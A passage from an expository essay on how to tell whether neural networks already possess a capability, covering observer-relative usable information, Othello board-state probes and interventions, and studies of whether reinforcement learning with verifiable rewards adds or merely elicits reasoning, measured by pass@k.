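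If someone decrypts the order for her, the amount rises from zero to 1 bit. This can't happen with Claude Shannon's standard measure, under which processing a message never adds information about anything else. Shannon's measure is the special case in which the family contains every possible predictor. An observer with unlimited computing power could already have worked out the time of the attack from the encrypted order.

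Under this definition, the measurement depends on the observer, although it seemed to concern only the inside of the network. Whether the wires from the keypad carry usable information about the sum depends on whether the family includes predictors that can add. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly says that the amount depends on the reader's built-in biases and the range of patterns the reader can express, as well as on the network's internal state.

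The amount of usable information depends on the chosen family of predictors, much as velocity depends on a frame of reference. Once someone has chosen a family, that amount is a mathematical fact, even if nobody calculates it. Allowing every predictor doesn't avoid the choice, because any state that preserves the input would then contain everything computable from it. For example, the table box would contain the sum as soon as someone pressed the keys.

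The most relevant evidence of what a network can do is what its own later layers can read from its activity. An outside probe may find the board position or the part of speech there, but this information doesn't help the network unless those layers can use it.

### Changing the board

Researchers can test whether a network's later layers use a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a network that had learned to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as an ordered list of the squares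 played. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To see whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, but such a probe might itself have worked out the board from the moves. As a control, the researchers tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it misclassified about a quarter of squares. This suggests that training had produced something for the probe to read. But the untrained network may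 instead have scrambled the moves too badly for a probe to reconstruct the board.

The intervention by Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They chose a square, adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed to the other colour, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the information the probe read, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board instead of the real one.

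Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report results for 1,000 test positions. Without intervention, the network made an average of 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. With Li and colleagues' intervention, the average fell to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The intervention changed only one disc, so the network itself must have computed which moves were now legal.

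Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found that linear probes had done badly because the labels were wrong. With the same network and type of probe, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to over 99 per cent when the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't easily make that switch. What a simple probe finds therefore depends on the labels as well as on the family of predictors. With the new labels, researchers could change a disc by adding a single pattern to the network's activity at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors to 0.10.

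The network doesn't always need the full board to find a legal move. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it may have a simpler method for positions where few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves. But interventions on its representation of the board still worked in late positions, so the network probably uses more than one method.

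*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) presents training on Othello as further evidence that language models can learn the structure and rules of a complex system instead of merely memorising patterns. The interventions at least partly support this for Othello, but they are much weaker evidence about language models in general, because this network learned one small game with exact rules from millions of examples.

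An intervention can add the capability it is meant to reveal, just as a probe can compute an answer instead of reading it from the network. Replacing all of an untrained network's parameters with those of the Othello network would make it predict legal moves, but this wouldn't show that the untrained network could already do so. One control is to try the same intervention on a network that should lack the capability. Park and colleagues' method of adding blue and subtracting large failed on copies from early in training, so it passes this test. The directions alone weren't enough to make a small blue circle, and the later copies must have contributed something that the early ones lacked.

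## Whether further training adds a capability or brings one out

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, usually only slightly, which makes the model's later successes hard to interpret. If engineers fine-tune a model on a million French sentences paired with English translations and it then translates French well, they may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one. With enough examples and computation, they could get the same result from a large network with random parameters, which could not translate anything before training.

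Harding and Sharadin accept that fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts with an old model's parameters. They count the fine-tuned model as a different model, so its successes don't belong to the original. They do treat its successes as indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with, for example, the original training. They also suggest that the amount of fine-tuning a capability needs could measure how hard it is to bring out.

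### How much training counts as little

If further training is measured against the original training, then, oddly, the more computation the original training used, the more teaching counts as "very little". Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for three months. A thousandth of that computation would be ten chips running for three months, far more than is needed to teach a small network to add from scratch.

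Counting the training examples is more informative. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on ten sums, and the model then correctly adds all 10,000 pairs that the sealed boxes accept. The ten examples can't have supplied the other 9,990 answers. The model probably got most of them from a rule, which it either had already or worked out from the examples.

A control like Hewitt and Liang's would help to decide whether fine-tuning added the capability or brought it out. The tester makes up an operation, such as tripling the first number and subtracting the second, and checks that it is about as hard as addition for untrained networks to learn. Then she fine-tunes the original model on ten examples of it. If the model learns the made-up operation as fast as it learned addition, its success with addition shows only that it learns quickly. If it needs thousands of examples, it probably already had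 some of what addition requires before fine-tuning.

What the model had before fine-tuning may still fall short of the capability. A violinist needs fewer lessons than an accountant to learn the cello, but that doesn't mean she could already play it. The amount of fine-tuning a model needs measures how close it was to having a capability, and no particular amount marks the point where the model already had it.

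### Right at least once

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. A translated sentence shows a model what to write, but some training only scores what the model has written. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, not from worked solutions, this training may bring out reasoning that the *base model*, the model before this training, could already do.

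Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion with a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶).

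A model that outperforms another when each gets one attempt per problem can do worse when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 per cent of attempts, and the trained version solves one of them on 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With more attempts, the trained model can't get above 50 per cent, but the base model passes 50 per cent at 14 attempts and keeps rising towards 100.

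Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their comparisons. For mathematics, they tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some sets and up to 1,024 on others. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

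In one experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through its further training and tested it on 821 problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They also found that a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

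Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do, but their own results include small exceptions. In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. When they compared six training algorithms, all the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at *k* = 256 on one set of mathematics problems (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2). These differences may be noise, but they make it safer to conclude that further training usually adds little than that it can't add anything.

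Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as the more likely of its own solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues think it learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This is plausible because a worked solution can contain steps that the model would almost never have written itself, while a verdict on the model's own attempts contains no steps.

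### Right answers and sound reasoning

When *k* is high, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt. In 1,024 attempts, it would have a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once, though it would be no better at mathematics than UNIFORM.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, which it got right on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six.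 The AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, since a program rarely passes all its tests by accident.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the measure to count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as before by plain pass@*k*, but the trained model stayed ahead by the new measure at every *k* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The difference was much smaller on two other sets, where the base model already solved the problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on a set that included many physics problems.

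People couldn't read so many solutions, so another language model judged the reasoning. With more attempts, the judge is more likely to approve a flawed solution by mistake, just as the model is more likely to reach a right answer by luck. If the judge wrongly approved 1 per cent of flawed solutions, a model that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning 256 times would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one solution approved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge assess each solution several times, and the trained model still scored highly when every verdict had to be favourable. They also checked some of the judgements by hand.

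They suggest how training with a program that checks only answers could improve a model's reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent of the time, and a quarter of the model's attempts are sound. The average success rate is 37.5 per cent (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20). The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Sound attempts tend to do better than average, so training makes them more common and flawed attempts rarer.

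This explanation assumes that the base model sometimes reasons soundly already. If it never did, the comparison would have no sound attempts to favour. The explanation therefore accounts for how sound reasoning could become common, but not for how a model could produce its first sound solution to a problem. Someone who thinks that training only brings out existing abilities can accept it.

### Problems the base model never solved

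Problems that a model can solve after training but could never solve before would be better evidence of a new capability. ProRL (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if it goes on for long enough. It suggested that earlier experiments had kept to a single subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@*k*.

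Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked directly for problems that a model becomes able to solve only after further training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for mathematics and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some of these became solvable early in training. However, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell, which hid the gains.

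Longer ordinary training made this worse. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If its chance of success is one in eight, pass@256 is already close to 100 per cent, and further training on that problem can't noticeably raise it. But the training continues to reinforce the solutions that the model already writes most often, which can make the model lose rarer solutions to other problems.

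They then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult sets. The result is surprising because these problems provided no right answers to reinforce, so training could only make the wrong attempts less likely. It counts against the idea that reinforcement learning can only repeat successes it has already observed.

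This result doesn't show that the model previously had no chance of solving these problems. A model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent on a problem would fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. Training might have raised that rate to 2 per cent, which would make the problem look newly solvable. The gains were also small. With a fuller version of the method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on four sets of problems, but the largest improvement, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, was three more problems out of 30.

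*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a copy saved during the model's original training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. The paper hypothesizes that the model had already learned from the worked solutions what it would otherwise have discovered. But 32 attempts may be too few to show this, since many of Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained versions only with more attempts.

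*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model could solve and the trained model can't. It recommends that researchers report these problems as well as the final score. Its training method protects solutions that the base model can already find. It says that developers need something else, such as a stronger teacher, search or tools, to get a model to solve further problems. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

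### Four meanings of "latent"

Suppose a base model solves a problem by sound reasoning on 1 per cent of attempts, and after further training it solves the problem on 60 per cent. Researchers could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the base model had a latent capability, because they use "latent" in at least four ways.

The weakest requirement is that the probability of success be above zero. A language model normally gives every possible fragment of text some probability, so it has some chance of writing any text. The base model therefore meets the requirement, but so does UNIFORM, for any task that it could complete by writing text. The sampling setting used in a test can change this. Yue's group and Chen's group both used a common setting that excludes the least likely fragments, which makes some texts impossible.

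Pass@*k* sets a higher but somewhat arbitrary standard. With 256 attempts, a problem has an even chance of counting as solved if the model's success rate is about 0.27 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, a quarter of that rate is enough. A researcher who calls a problem solvable if the model solves it at least once in *k* attempts is therefore setting a minimum success rate when she chooses *k*.

"Latent" can also refer to the capacity to learn, which is an iterated potentiality in Vetter's sense. The base model had this capacity, since it did learn. But the same is true of any model that is trained successfully, including the translator that began as random numbers. If this is all "latent" means, training can never add a capability that wasn't already latent, and there is nothing to dispute about reasoning. The amount of training needed is more useful, because it distinguishes a model that needed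 ten examples from one that needed ten million.

A more demanding view of capability, close to Harding and Sharadin's, requires reliable success under some prompt or other background conditions. A success rate of 1 per cent may be enough for a mathematician who can check each proof by computer, but it is far too low for someone who needs an invoice added up correctly the first time. Where that rate is too low, the base model might still succeed reliably under better conditions. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and often used the same prompt as in the further training. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every set when a correct answer counted wherever the model had marked it, so some of the apparent gains from training come from learning where to put the answer.

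Changing the procedure that picks each fragment can also have a large effect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites work by Karan and Du (2025) that matched the results of reinforcement learning without any training, by repeatedly resampling a base model's output, guided by the probabilities the model assigned. This is better evidence of ability than a high pass@256, because the resampling used only information from the base model, whereas someone has to know the right answer to pick it out of 256 attempts.

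Finally, a capability might count as latent only if its mechanism is already inside the model. Bangera and Gupta cite a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning meets this condition. The study found patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning in base models and concluded that further training teaches models when to use them.

Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. They put arithmetic mistakes into its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. Given one state with a mistake and one without, the probes picked out the one with the mistake about 80 to 84 per cent of the time, with no clear change during training. A similar probe could distinguish early copies of the model from late ones at the final answer, but barely at the reasoning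 steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model chose its answers but not how it reasoned.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the model's representation of certain arithmetic mistakes stayed about the same. Detecting a mistake is different from finding a solution. The earliest copy Bangera and Gupta examined had also been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the comparison leaves out the model before this training began. They argue that a rise in pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent proves that the knowledge was already there. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* treats a rise at large *k* as the sign that training has expanded what a model can do. The rise is also only three of the 128 problems Bangera and Gupta used.

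A more convincing test would follow the method that Nanda, Chan and colleagues used on the adding network. Researchers would have to identify the mechanism the trained model uses to solve a given kind of problem, find that mechanism in the base model, and show that the base model's own later layers can use it. If they found only some of its parts in the base model, training would have added the rest.
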